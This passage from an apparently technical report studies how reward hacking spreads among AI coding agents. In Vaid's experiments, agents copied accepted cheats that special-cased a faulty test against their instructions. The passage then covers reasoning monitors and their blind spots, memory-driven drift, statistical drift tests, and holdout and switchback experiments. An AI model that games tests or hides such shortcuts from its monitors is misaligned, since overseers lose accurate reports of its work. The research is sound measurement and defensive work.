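An agent's context may also include other agents' work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on whether cheating spreads this way. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. Its instructions were to write no code specially for the tests, and to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7 percent of the time when working alone.

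In one experiment, agents worked in teams of 4 or 16 and could read their teammates' submissions from the previous round. An automatic label marked a submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a cheating submission labeled as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the teams where nobody had cheated may have had problems that were harder to cheat on. When Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the agents saw, showing them one instead of none raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent. With GPT-4.1, the rate rose from 9 to 86 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

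In the teams' opening round, 33 percent of agents cheated even though they had no examples to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions that described the proxy reward, saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with this sentence in their instructions, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions left it out.

Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. Adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance lowered copying from 96 to 68 percent. An accepted cheat may act as permission, as Vaid suggests, but even a rejected one supplies code that passes the test.

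To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. The share of agents who cheated grew from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. It was 44 percent among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 percent among the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12 percent. In a separate experiment, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82 percent did so if the system had accepted the cheat before the warning.

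Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, and honest agents could never pass all the tests. Correct programs usually pass real test suites, so agents have less reason to cheat there. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating didn't become a permanent habit. But a cheat could spread the same way between agents that share a code repository or memory. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, which would block at least some cheats.

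### How memory differs from weights

A memory can change after one conversation, so it can alter an agent's behaviour faster than training usually does. Shao and colleagues also trained models on coding tasks that the models had set themselves, and measured safety every ten steps for 200 steps. Safety declined gradually, whereas the customer-service agent changed abruptly after a single refund. Training can also act quickly, as when the GPT-4o update changed ChatGPT's behaviour within days, but that required a new training run and a release.

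Engineers can also read a memory. They could search the customer-service agent's log, find the refund that started the habit and delete it, which they can't do with one example that has influenced billions of weights. But if the agent has given 20 more refunds since then, deleting the first leaves 20 records that reinforce the same habit. What the agent learned may also be stored in several places. Liu and colleagues found that OpenClaw agents kept what they had learned in six forms, including log files, Python code and their core instructions.

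Starting a new conversation can remove much of the influence of an earlier cheat. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents that continued in the same conversation after seeing a cheat accepted went on to cheat on their next problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39 percent. The notes evidently passed on little of the influence, though a memory that stores whole interactions might pass on more.

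Separate memories also allow each user's agent to drift separately. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents from the same frozen model, and every month 1 percent of the unaffected ones learn a bad shortcut from an incident. After a year, about 11 percent have the habit. Testing the model with an empty memory would not reveal it. Average use of the shortcut across all the agents would rise by about one percentage point a month, which looks like slow drift, even though each affected agent changed all at once. Statistical monitoring would have to follow individual agents to distinguish these sudden changes from gradual ones.

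### Supervising what an agent learns

A monitor can check an agent's reasoning before the agent acts. Das and colleagues built one for Kimi K2.5 that looks for risks the agent has raised but not resolved, such as a plan to include private information. On test data, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about nine in ten failures that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 54.8 percent of those that came from tools. An agent can reason harmlessly and then call a flawed tool. The method also needs access to the agent's reasoning, which xAI encrypts for Grok 4.3.

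Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, intervene earlier, while models train on problems they set themselves. A second language model reviews the problems, reasoning, answers and results, and software adds a summary of its criticisms to the instructions for later training steps. This process updates the weights, but the researchers also tested the finished models on the misleading-memory cases from Shao and colleagues.

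For one model with 8 billion parameters, training without supervision lowered the share of cases in which it resisted the memory from 61.0 to 34.1 percent. Adding ANCHOR to the trained model raised that share to 73.2 percent, compared with 43.9 percent for a fixed safety prompt. The benefit varied widely between models. A 4-billion-parameter model improved from 29.3 to 53.7 percent, while a 3-billion-parameter coding model didn't improve. The test has only about 40 cases, so small differences aren't reliable.

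These results, like those of *COBALT*, suggest that training can make a model more or less likely to follow bad information in its context. But ANCHOR doesn't check what an agent stores after release. A more direct safeguard for the customer-service agent would be to have someone check whether a refund was justified before the software records it as a success. This would cost more than storing the customer's rating, and the company might have to wait weeks to learn whether medical advice was right.

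## Statistical tests for slow drift

Drift is a gradual change in behaviour or data over many updates. Whether engineers notice it depends largely on which earlier version they compare against and whether their test adds up evidence over time.

### Comparing each update with the last

Suppose an assistant's quality, on a 100-point scale, falls by 0.1 points with every update. Engineers test each new version against the previous one, and an alarm sounds if the new version appears at least 0.9 points worse. The measured difference has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 0.3 points.

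Random error would set off the alarm in 0.13 percent of comparisons if there were no drift, and the drift raises that chance only to 0.38 percent. At one update every five hours, the product goes through 144 updates in a month and loses 14.4 points, but the expected number of alarms is only about 0.5. Even if an alarm sounds, engineers who repeat the comparison will probably measure a much smaller difference and conclude that the alarm was false.

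A larger test could detect smaller changes, but it would need many more questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) puts the smallest reliably detectable change at 2.8 standard errors, for a test that catches a real change 80 percent of the time and has a 5 percent false-alarm rate. That is 0.84 points here. Halving the detectable change takes four times as many questions, so detecting a change of 0.1 points would take about 71 times as many. A 5 percent false-alarm rate would also produce about seven false alarms a month.

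The company can instead compare every version with a fixed reference, such as the first version it released. The expected difference then grows by 0.1 points per update and reaches the alarm level after nine updates, or 45 hours. If the errors in successive comparisons are independent, the alarm has an 83 percent chance of sounding by then. Without drift, false alarms are as rare as before.

Engineers could also add up the differences between consecutive versions, but the sum of nine independent comparisons has a standard error of 0.9 points, three times that of one direct comparison with the reference.

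### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

The alarm above uses only the latest comparison. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, also uses earlier ones. It starts at $S_0 = 0$ and calculates

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu_0 - k).$$

Here $x_t$ is the measured loss of quality relative to the fixed reference, and $\mu_0$ is the average loss when nothing has changed, which is zero in the example. The allowance $k$ stops small random losses from piling up. The sum never goes below zero, so a long good period can't offset a later decline. The test raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$.

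With $k = 0.15$ and $h = 1.43$, CUSUM has about the same false-alarm rate as the simpler alarm, one in roughly 740 updates, or five months. Ignoring random error, it runs as follows:

| Update | Loss against the reference | $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1.25 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 1.80 |

With CUSUM, the alarm sounds at the seventh update instead of the ninth. CUSUM helps more when a loss is small and constant. If quality drops once by 0.3 points, the simpler alarm takes 44 updates on average to sound, and CUSUM takes about ten.

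CUSUM also needs a fixed reference. If $x_t$ is the loss since the previous version, it averages 0.1, which is less than the allowance, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. The average wait for an alarm is then about 77 updates, by which time the product has lost nearly 8 points. Re-estimating $\mu_0$ every week causes a similar problem, because each week's loss becomes part of the next week's baseline and a loss of 0.1 points a week always stays within the allowance.

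### Baselines that follow the data

Some tests estimate the baseline from the data as they arrive. This is convenient when nobody knows the normal level in advance, but slow drift can then shift the baseline. The Page-Hinkley test replaces $\mu_0$ with the average of all values so far, $\bar{x}_i$, and calculates

$$m_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} (x_i - \bar{x}_i - \delta).$$

The test raises an alarm when $m_t$ is more than $\lambda$ above its lowest earlier value. *FLAME* (2024) explains that one setting controls the test's tolerance ($\delta$ here) and the other controls its false-alarm rate ($\lambda$ here). With $\delta = 0.15$ and $\lambda = 1.43$, the example's alarm sounds at the twelfth update instead of the seventh because the average rises half as fast as the loss. A long stable period before the drift would hold the average down and shorten the delay.

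Adaptive windowing, or ADWIN, keeps a window of recent data. As *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) describes it, the algorithm looks for a way to split the window into an older and a newer part with clearly different averages. If it finds one, it signals drift and discards the older part. For $n$ scores between 0 and 1, split into parts of size $n_0$ and $n_1$, the original rule requires a difference of at least

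$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}},$$

where $\delta$ now sets the tolerance for false alarms.

Suppose the average score falls by one millionth with each record, and $\delta = 0.002$. The window grows to about 53,000 records before its two halves differ by 0.026, which is enough to signal drift. ADWIN then drops the older records, and the lower level becomes the new baseline. It may signal drift repeatedly, but each signal reflects only the change within the current window, not the total loss since release. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) derives the general result that if the average changes by $b$ per step, the window grows to a size of order $b^{-2/3}$, and the change within it is of order $b^{1/3}$.

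Sources disagree about how well ADWIN handles gradual change. *FLAME* calls it effective because the window can grow long. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) used ADWIN to decide when to retrain simple classifiers, and it triggered no retraining in any of 27 configurations where the drift was gradual and the model also learned from every record. Dasari used a window of 500 records. By the formula above, the error rates in the two halves of such a window must differ by more than 23 percentage points for ADWIN to detect a change, so the short window probably explains part of the disagreement.

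The classifier's own learning explains the rest. It adapted as the data changed, so its error rate stayed steady and ADWIN had no change to detect. This was harmless in Dasari's experiments, where accuracy was the true objective, but a steady error rate can also hide a change for the worse in a product's users.

### False alarms and delay

A more sensitive test detects drift sooner but raises more false alarms. Statisticians usually measure false alarms by the average run length, the average time to an alarm when nothing has changed. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts that Gary Lorden gave this trade-off its standard form in 1971. In his formulation, the best test among those with at least a given average run length has the shortest average delay in the worst case. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) notes that CUSUM is optimal in this sense. However, this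 result applies to an abrupt change between two known distributions, whereas slow drift is gradual and not known in advance.

For a version of CUSUM that adds up log-likelihood ratios, with threshold $b$, *First-order optimal sequential subspace change-point detection* (2018) gives the approximations

$$\text{average run length} \approx \frac{e^b}{K}, \qquad \text{average delay} \approx \frac{b}{I},$$

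where $K$ is a constant and $I$ is the KL divergence between the data after the change and the data before it. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds about $2.3/I$ to the delay. If scores follow a normal distribution, $I$ is half the square of the change measured in standard errors. For a change of one standard error, the extra delay is about five updates. For a change of a tenth of a standard error it is 460 updates, or more than three months at five hours each.

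A fixed threshold can also use up a team's limited number of retrainings before the drift begins. Dasari tested a policy that retrained a frozen model whenever its recent error rate exceeded a set level, until it reached the limit. When retraining was quick, random fluctuations triggered an average of 11.7 retrainings before the drift and left none for afterwards.

*Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) points out that a test can meet its target for average run length while concentrating its false alarms in certain periods, and that a false alarm may still be certain eventually. Monitoring many quantities makes false alarms more frequent. If a company runs 100 independent tests that each raise a false alarm every 740 updates on average, it will get one about every 37 hours. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) develops rules that limit false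 discoveries across many data streams.

### Tests that allow continuous checking

An ordinary significance test assumes that the analyst looks at the result once. An engineer who runs a fresh test at the 5 percent level after every update has about an even chance of a false alarm within 14 updates, or three days.

A common way to check for drift is to test a rolling window of recent scores after each new score. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) reports that when this method was used to monitor AI judges, it raised false alarms on one dataset in 75 percent of the runs in which nothing had changed.

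Li's alternative is an e-process, which works like the wealth of a gambler betting that quality has fallen. The wealth starts at 1, and each new score $g_i$ between 0 and 1 multiplies it by

$$1 + \lambda_i(q_0 - g_i),$$

where $q_0$ is the normal average score and $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier scores. If nothing has changed, each factor averages 1, so the gambler has no way to make money on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the wealth has at most a probability $\alpha$ of ever reaching $1/\alpha$, no matter how often engineers look.

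For example, let $q_0 = 0.8$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, so that the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 20. A score of 0.6 multiplies the wealth by 1.1, and a score of 1 multiplies it by 0.9. If the average score falls to 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the alarm sounds after roughly 70 scores.

In Li's tests, e-processes running in both directions raised false alarms in 3 percent of unchanged runs. When Li replaced the judge with a slightly more lenient version, the e-processes detected the change in 97 percent of runs on one dataset and 83 percent on another. A carefully calibrated Page-Hinkley test detected it in only 8 percent of runs on the first dataset and 40 percent on the second.

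An e-process with a fixed bet tends to lose wealth while nothing is wrong, which delays the alarm if drift starts late. *E-detectors* (2022) solves this by combining e-processes that start at different times. In one version the evidence follows

$$M_t = L_t \max(1, M_{t-1}),$$

where $L_t$ is the latest factor. An alarm at $M_t \ge b$ has an average run length of at least $b$. A company can instead limit the chance of ever having a false alarm, but the delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the time at which the change begins.

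### When the model changes its own inputs

A measured decline may come from the model or from the requests it receives. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) adds tools, retrieval systems and the user feedback loop as further sources of drift. Write $d_t(u)$ for the share of requests of type $u$ at time $t$ and $q_t(u)$ for the model's average quality on them. The change in overall quality since release is

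$$\sum_u \big[d_t(u) - d_0(u)\big]\, q_0(u) + \sum_u d_t(u)\,\big[q_t(u) - q_0(u)\big].$$

The first sum measures input drift and the second measures policy drift, and the two can cancel. Suppose 80 percent of requests are easy and score 90 for quality, while 20 percent are hard and score 60, so the average is 84. Later versions score 87 on easy requests and 57 on hard ones, but only 10 percent of requests are now hard, so the average is still 84. Running the original version on the new requests would give an average of 87, which shows that the model has become 3 points worse.

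This calculation doesn't explain why the hard requests stopped coming. Users may have finished a difficult project, or they may have learned that the assistant handles such requests badly. In the second case, the model's decline caused the input drift that hid the decline.

Retraining, the usual response to drift, can also make matters worse. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) describes a standard procedure that retrains the model on recent data once the detector signals a change. This makes sense if the outside world has changed, but if the model has changed its users, retraining fits the next version to those changed users.

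A statistical test can detect drift only in a quantity that is being recorded. In the bandit example with two items, a CUSUM test on the click rate would never have signalled a decline, because the rate rose while users left. Cursor noticed Composer's falling edit rate because it was tracking that rate.

### The checkerboard test

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for performative drift, which is drift caused by a model's own predictions. The test replaces the model's predictions for some incoming cases with a fixed pattern that alternates over time.

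Suppose a lender describes each applicant by a number between −1 and 1. For the first 1,000 applications, it approves everyone with a positive number and rejects the rest, and for the next 1,000 it does the reverse. If approval attracts similar applicants, the share with positive numbers will tend to rise in the first period and fall in the second, a pattern that a recession is unlikely to produce.

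Within each period, the test compares the first 100 cases with the last 100. It collects the changes separately for correct and incorrect predictions, then checks statistically whether the two sets differ. In simulations of 100,000 cases, detection improved with longer periods and stronger feedback. Sudden and gradual changes from other causes interfered little with detection unless they came faster than the periods alternated. False detections occurred in 0 to 20 percent of runs, depending on the experiment, even though the significance level was 1 percent.

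The test works poorly alongside a live model that influences the same people. In one setting, the test detected the drift in every run when it made all the predictions, in 58 percent of runs when a simple live classifier made a quarter of them, and in 4 percent when the classifier made half. The classifier quickly pushed the population into a stable state, leaving no further drift to detect. A company would therefore have to run the test early, before its product had finished changing its users.

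Gower-Winter and colleagues also tried two ordinary drift detectors with that classifier. ADWIN detected all but the weakest feedback, although it can't tell performative drift from other kinds. An error-based detector never detected the feedback, because the feedback didn't increase the classifier's errors.

The checkerboard test requires deliberate mistakes. It gives every kind of case each of two labels half the time, so half of its predictions are wrong. A lender would have to reject good applicants and approve bad ones, and an assistant might have to flatter some users on purpose. Nobody has tried the test on real performative drift. On three real datasets with artificial feedback added, it worked well on two but failed on credit card data in which only 0.172 percent of cases belonged to one class. Randomised comparisons between groups of users can answer some of the same questions with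 fewer deliberate errors.

### Test sets that go stale or become targets

A fixed reference is most useful with a fixed set of test questions, but users' requests change and the questions gradually stop representing them. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on both a permanent set and a fresh one. It also proposes measuring how often two consecutive versions choose different outcomes, such as answering, abstaining or passing the request to a person:

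$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_x\big[g_t(x) \ne g_{t+1}(x)\big],$$

where $g_t(x)$ is the outcome version $t$ chooses for request $x$. *RADE* acknowledges that this misses changes in the content of an answer, so an assistant that became more flattering could score zero. Comparing only consecutive versions also leaves the total unknown. If each of 144 updates changes 0.5 percent of outcomes, the last version could differ from the first on as many as 72 percent of requests, or on none if later updates reverse earlier ones. Applying the same measure to the first and latest versions would settle this.

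A test set can also become a target. If a team picks the best of ten equally good candidates using scores with a standard error of 0.3 points, the winner's score will be about 0.46 points too high on average. Releasing only versions that pass a test adds an outer selection loop, which favours versions that do well on that test's particular questions. The team can guard against this by keeping a second test set that it uses only to monitor drift.

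### Judges that change

An AI judge can drift as well, for instance when its provider updates the model. Li separates the judge's drift from the product's with an anchor set of 200 answers that people have already scored. The current judge rescores one anchor for every five new answers from the product. The anchors never change, so a shift in their scores must come from the judge.

Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, which lowered most of its scores and could make the product look worse. The method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in all 120 on another. It needs enough anchors, though. With 50 anchors rescored a quarter as often, it attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed.

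In half of the runs with the stricter prompt, the product had also got worse. When both alarms go off close together, Li's rule attributes them to the judge, because the judge's scores are no longer reliable evidence about the product. The product may therefore also have got worse when the rule identifies a problem with the judge. The anchors can also become outdated if people's standards change.

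Li found that averaging over all topics can hide a decline. When quality fell mildly on one topic, a single test on the pooled scores never detected it at any of three sampling rates, while separate tests for each topic did. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the average rating similarly hid the harm to vulnerable users.

### Measuring behaviour across versions

Kaplan takes similar care when measuring changes in a model's general behaviour, such as whether it accepts human oversight. Before comparing two versions, Kaplan compares two samples of answers from the same version, because any difference between those must be noise. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers, so asking more questions would improve precision more than using a better judge. If the same judge scores both versions, any constant bias it has cancels out.

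To test the method, Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, some of it harmful. With 30 questions, each in six wordings, the smallest detectable change ranged from about 3 to 11 percentage points. In a preliminary run, an overall score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't change even though two of them clearly did.

One model was trained on 75 percent harmful advice and compared with a version trained only on correct advice. When both reasoned before answering, the first model gave the aligned answer to questions about its own interests 1.2 points less often, which is within the margin of error. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30.4 points. A company that tests only the default setting, with reasoning on, could miss a large change and then expose users to it by switching reasoning off to save money.

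The unmodified model's results also varied by up to about 3 points between servers. Evaluators should therefore rerun the fixed reference alongside each new version, since its old score may have come from different equipment.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual check of several Claude models on programming tasks. Some versions returned data in a different format or added explanations when the prompt asked only for code. An overall correctness score can miss these differences. One database function passed every test on one day and failed a security test the next, though the model's name hadn't changed. The paper suggests a silent change in infrastructure, but random variation could also explain it. Repeating each day's test, as Kaplan does, would help distinguish the two explanations.

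For systems that repeatedly improve themselves, *SAHOO* (2026) proposes tracking changes in vocabulary, format and the overall statistics of outputs. These changes take little compute to measure and need no human labels, but tracking them can raise false alarms when a model's style changes harmlessly and can miss worse advice given in the same style.

### Simulated "alignment drift"

Several papers describe AI agents that gradually depart from their intended behaviour over long use. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that task success fell from 87.3 percent in stable systems to 50.6 percent in drifting ones, and that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows in which the simulation also defined the correct answers, so they depend on its assumptions and don't measure deployed agents.

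Some of Rath's results are partly circular. Rath classifies systems as drifting using a score that includes how often people intervene and how often agents agree, then reports that drifting systems had more interventions and more conflicts.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes alignment drift in which no single step looks abnormal. It gives a rough figure of 1,000 interactions for this drift, citing *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026). Lam and colleagues call their framework conceptual, so it is weak support for any numerical threshold.

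*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) is also conceptual. It mainly suggests that an assistant may come to rely more on its history with a user and less on the current message, while the user finds it increasingly helpful. This is plausible, and if it happens, satisfaction ratings would rise during the drift. Testing this would require following the same users for months, and Chu found no benchmark for threats that build up across sessions.

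## Comparison groups, delayed outcomes and rollback

A statistical test can show that users' satisfaction has fallen by three points since January, but not whether updates to the product caused the fall. The season, a competitor's new product or a change in who signs up could have the same effect. To find out, a company must estimate what would have happened without its updates. Companies usually do this by withholding the updates from randomly chosen users or at randomly chosen times.

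### What a short A/B test leaves out

An A/B test estimates the effect of one update. It assigns users to versions at random, so outside events affect both groups alike. But earlier versions have already influenced the users in both groups, and the test usually ends before their habits can change.

Adding up the results of many short tests doesn't give the total effect of the updates. Suppose each update raises engagement by 0.1 percent at once and lowers it by 0.15 percent over the next three months. Every two-day test would show a gain. After 100 updates, the test results would add up to a gain of about 10 percent, but engagement would have fallen by about 5 percent once users had fully responded. The favourable A/B tests of OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update likewise measured users' immediate reactions.

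### Holdout groups

A holdout group is a random sample of users a company keeps on an old or neutral version for months or years. Collis writes in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of A/B tests a day and keep a holdout group that gets none of the changes, to measure their cumulative effect. For a product that learns from its users, the holdout group would use a frozen checkpoint while everyone else received the updates.

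The holdout group must be large enough to reveal slow drift. Suppose the updates shift some outcome by 0.01 standard deviations a month. Gauthier and colleagues' seven-week experiment on X would have been far too short to detect this. With 10,000 people in the holdout group and many more outside it, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 0.01. Kaplan's rule requires a difference of 2.8 standard errors, so the company could reliably detect the drift after about three months. With 100,000 people in the holdout group, it would take about one month.

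A frozen version also becomes outdated, so the updated version may do better overall even if it has learned to hack its reward. The company could start a new holdout group every few months and keep the older ones running. This would show roughly when the updates stopped helping, but it would also withhold real improvements from more people.

### How Google isolated slow learning by users

People who see many poor advertisements gradually stop looking at advertisements, which Google's researchers call ads blindness. Good advertisements have the opposite effect. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain why running an A/B test for longer wasn't enough to measure these changes. The immediate effect of showing more advertisements is often much larger than the effect of users' learning, and it varies with the season and with other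 changes to the system. Even a small variation in the immediate effect could hide the slower effect of learning.

Their first solution was a post-period. After showing two groups different advertisements for months, they gave both the same treatment. Any difference in clicking that remained had to come from what users had learned earlier. But a post-period gives no results until the different treatments end.

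To follow the learning as it happened, the researchers also drew a new random sample every day from a large pool of users on the ordinary version, and gave that sample the new version for one day only. On any given day, the one-day sample and the long-term group saw the same version and differed only in what they had seen before. Let $T_a^t$ be the average number of clicks on day $t$ among users who first got the new version on day $a$. The learning effect by day $t$ is then

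$$\hat\delta(t) = T_0^t - T_t^t,$$

and the long-term effect of the change is its effect on the first day plus the level at which $\hat\delta(t)$ settles. In ten experiments with different numbers and rankings of advertisements, users' willingness to click approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve.

Suppose, for illustration, that extra advertisements raise clicks by 10 percent on the first day, while learning gradually lowers them by $12(1 - e^{-t/60})$ percent after $t$ days, approaching 12 percent. On day 14 the net effect is still a gain of 7.5 percent. It reaches zero after about 107 days and settles at a loss of 2 percent.

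*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the learning depended on the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, including the pages those ads led to. The effect was strong on smartphones, and Google cut the number of ads in its mobile search results by about half over two years. It had already changed its ad auction in 2011 to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click.

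Google tracked people by browser cookies, which many users delete, so the long-term groups could have become unrepresentative. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that ad quality predicted the effects, and that any bias from deleted cookies is unlikely to depend on ad quality. They also acknowledge that an experiment on users can't measure how advertisers and publishers react.

Users may respond differently on other platforms. In a field experiment with 1,810 Facebook users, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) found that hiding 82 percent of advertisements increased time on the platform by only 6 percent. Replacing targeted advertisements with untargeted ones sharply reduced ad clicks and lowered long-run engagement. Time on a platform and willingness to click are different outcomes, so the two studies don't conflict, but a company can't safely rely on another company's estimate.

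### Separating changed users from a changed model

A company could adapt Google's design to a product that keeps learning. Each day it would give the current model to a small sample of the holdout group, for that day only. Let $Y(h, m)$ be average satisfaction among people whose habits formed with version $h$ and who are using model $m$ today. The total effect of the updates then has two parts:

$$Y(\text{new},\text{new}) - Y(\text{old},\text{old}) = \big[Y(\text{new},\text{new}) - Y(\text{old},\text{new})\big] + \big[Y(\text{old},\text{new}) - Y(\text{old},\text{old})\big].$$

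The first bracket measures how the updates have changed users, and the second measures how they have changed the model. Suppose regular users score 78, the holdout group scores 80, and the one-day sample scores 83. The current model is 3 points better for people the updates haven't affected, but the updates have made regular users 5 points harder to satisfy. A test on fixed questions would show only the improvement. If the assistant stores memories, the first bracket also includes the effect of those memories, because the one-day sample has none from the updated versions.

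### Users who leave

Comparisons can mislead if they average only over people who are still using the product. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, discuss a streaming service that inserts an advertisement between videos. Clicks on advertisements rise at first and then return to normal as people learn to ignore them, while some annoyed users quit. The researchers, who work for Huawei, propose comparing the total value each group will produce:

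$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t m(t)\,S(t)\,\Big|\,\text{new}\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t m(t)\,S(t)\,\Big|\,\text{old}\Big].$$

Here $m(t)$ is a user's clicks at time $t$, and $S(t)$ is 1 while the user stays and 0 after they leave. In the earlier two-item bandit example, switching from B to A raises the click rate from 8 to 10 percent but lowers this total by 4.7 clicks per new user.

Simionato and colleagues took 14 days of records from 41,768 users and added simulated effects of the advertisements. A conventional analysis of the first week gave an average effect of +0.32. The estimated long-term effect per active user was only 0.02, but the estimated change in total value was −0.70. The simulated effects followed exponential curves, which the method is designed to fit, so predicting real departures from two weeks of data would probably be harder. A simpler precaution is to keep everyone assigned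 to a group in its average and count those who have left as zero.

### When the groups share training data

An A/B test is reliable only if one group's treatment doesn't affect the other group. Recommenders often don't meet this condition because both versions retrain on data from all users. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias. Suppose a new algorithm would raise the share of sensational videos in everyone's feed from 10 to 30 percent. In a test on half the users, the pooled data might raise the old algorithm's share to 16 percent and limit the new one's to 24 percent. The test would then show a difference of 8 percentage points when the true effect is 20.

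Brennan and colleagues found signs of this in an experiment that assigned whole countries to one of two algorithms on a large recommender system. The new algorithm promoted recently published items. Among the countries that kept the old algorithm, people engaged more with the promoted items in those where viewing had overlapped more with viewing in the new-algorithm countries. The researchers caution that this comparison isn't fully rigorous.

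Sharing data can reverse the result of a comparison. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, study a test between a greedy bandit algorithm and one that explores, such as UCB. Alone, the greedy algorithm does worse because it can get stuck on a bad option. When the two share data, the exploring algorithm gives up some reward to find the best option, and the greedy one uses that data without the same loss. The greedy algorithm's regret then stays below a constant, and it appears to be the better of the two. A company that adopted it for everyone would lose the exploration that its good result depended on.

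They propose a check that fits how companies normally release changes. A company raises the apparent winner's share of traffic in stages and watches the average result over all users. If that average gets worse, the apparent winner is probably the wrong choice of algorithm.

Training each algorithm only on its own group's data removes this source of error but gives each less to learn from. If one group is much smaller, as holdout groups usually are, its algorithm is at a disadvantage. Brennan and colleagues describe a design in which two algorithms train separately on groups of equal size, while the remaining users stay on the old algorithm and are left out of the comparison. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) instead keeps the pooled data and weights each record by how likely it is to have come from each group. This uses more of the data but requires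 good estimates of those probabilities.

Users of a frozen holdout version still see what creators make for everyone else, so the comparison understates any harm from creators who adapt to the feed. Assigning whole countries to one version or the other would contain more of this effect but leave far fewer units to compare.

### Switching policies on and off at Lyft

When users compete for the same resources, a company can alternate between policies over time, switching everyone at once, in a design called a switchback. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023) used this design in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* to test Lyft's continually learning algorithm for matching drivers with riders.

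The algorithm keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of how much a driver at a given place and time, $s$, will earn over the following hours. After matching a driver to a trip, it updates the estimate:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma^d V(s') - V(s)\big],$$

where $r$ is the fare, $s'$ is the destination, $d$ is the length of the trip, $\gamma$ discounts later earnings and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. The algorithm then favours matches that increase drivers' expected earnings, including earnings from later trips.

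An ordinary A/B test wouldn't have worked. If the new algorithm matched half the riders and spread drivers better across the city, the other half would find a driver sooner too.

In a simplified version of Lyft's schedule, each week has 168 one-hour periods. For each pair of neighbouring hours in a region, a random draw decides which hour gets the new algorithm. The second week reverses the first, so each hour of the week, such as Monday at 8 a.m., runs once under each algorithm. The analysts discard data from just before and just after each switch. Most measures took two to three hours to settle after the new algorithm was switched on, because it could move drivers only by matching them to trips that riders had requested. Measuring its full effect therefore required periods of more than four hours, but longer periods give fewer comparisons each week.

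| Measure | Change with the learning algorithm |
|---|---|
| Requests for which Lyft found no driver | −13% |
| Rides cancelled by riders | −3% |
| Rides with a five-star rating | +1% |
| Revenue, annualised | more than +$30 million |

The revenue figure comes from Lyft's internal models. The first three measures are more informative about reward hacking, because the algorithm trains on fares rather than on them. Their improvement is good evidence that the algorithm didn't raise drivers' measured earnings at riders' expense, at least in the short run.

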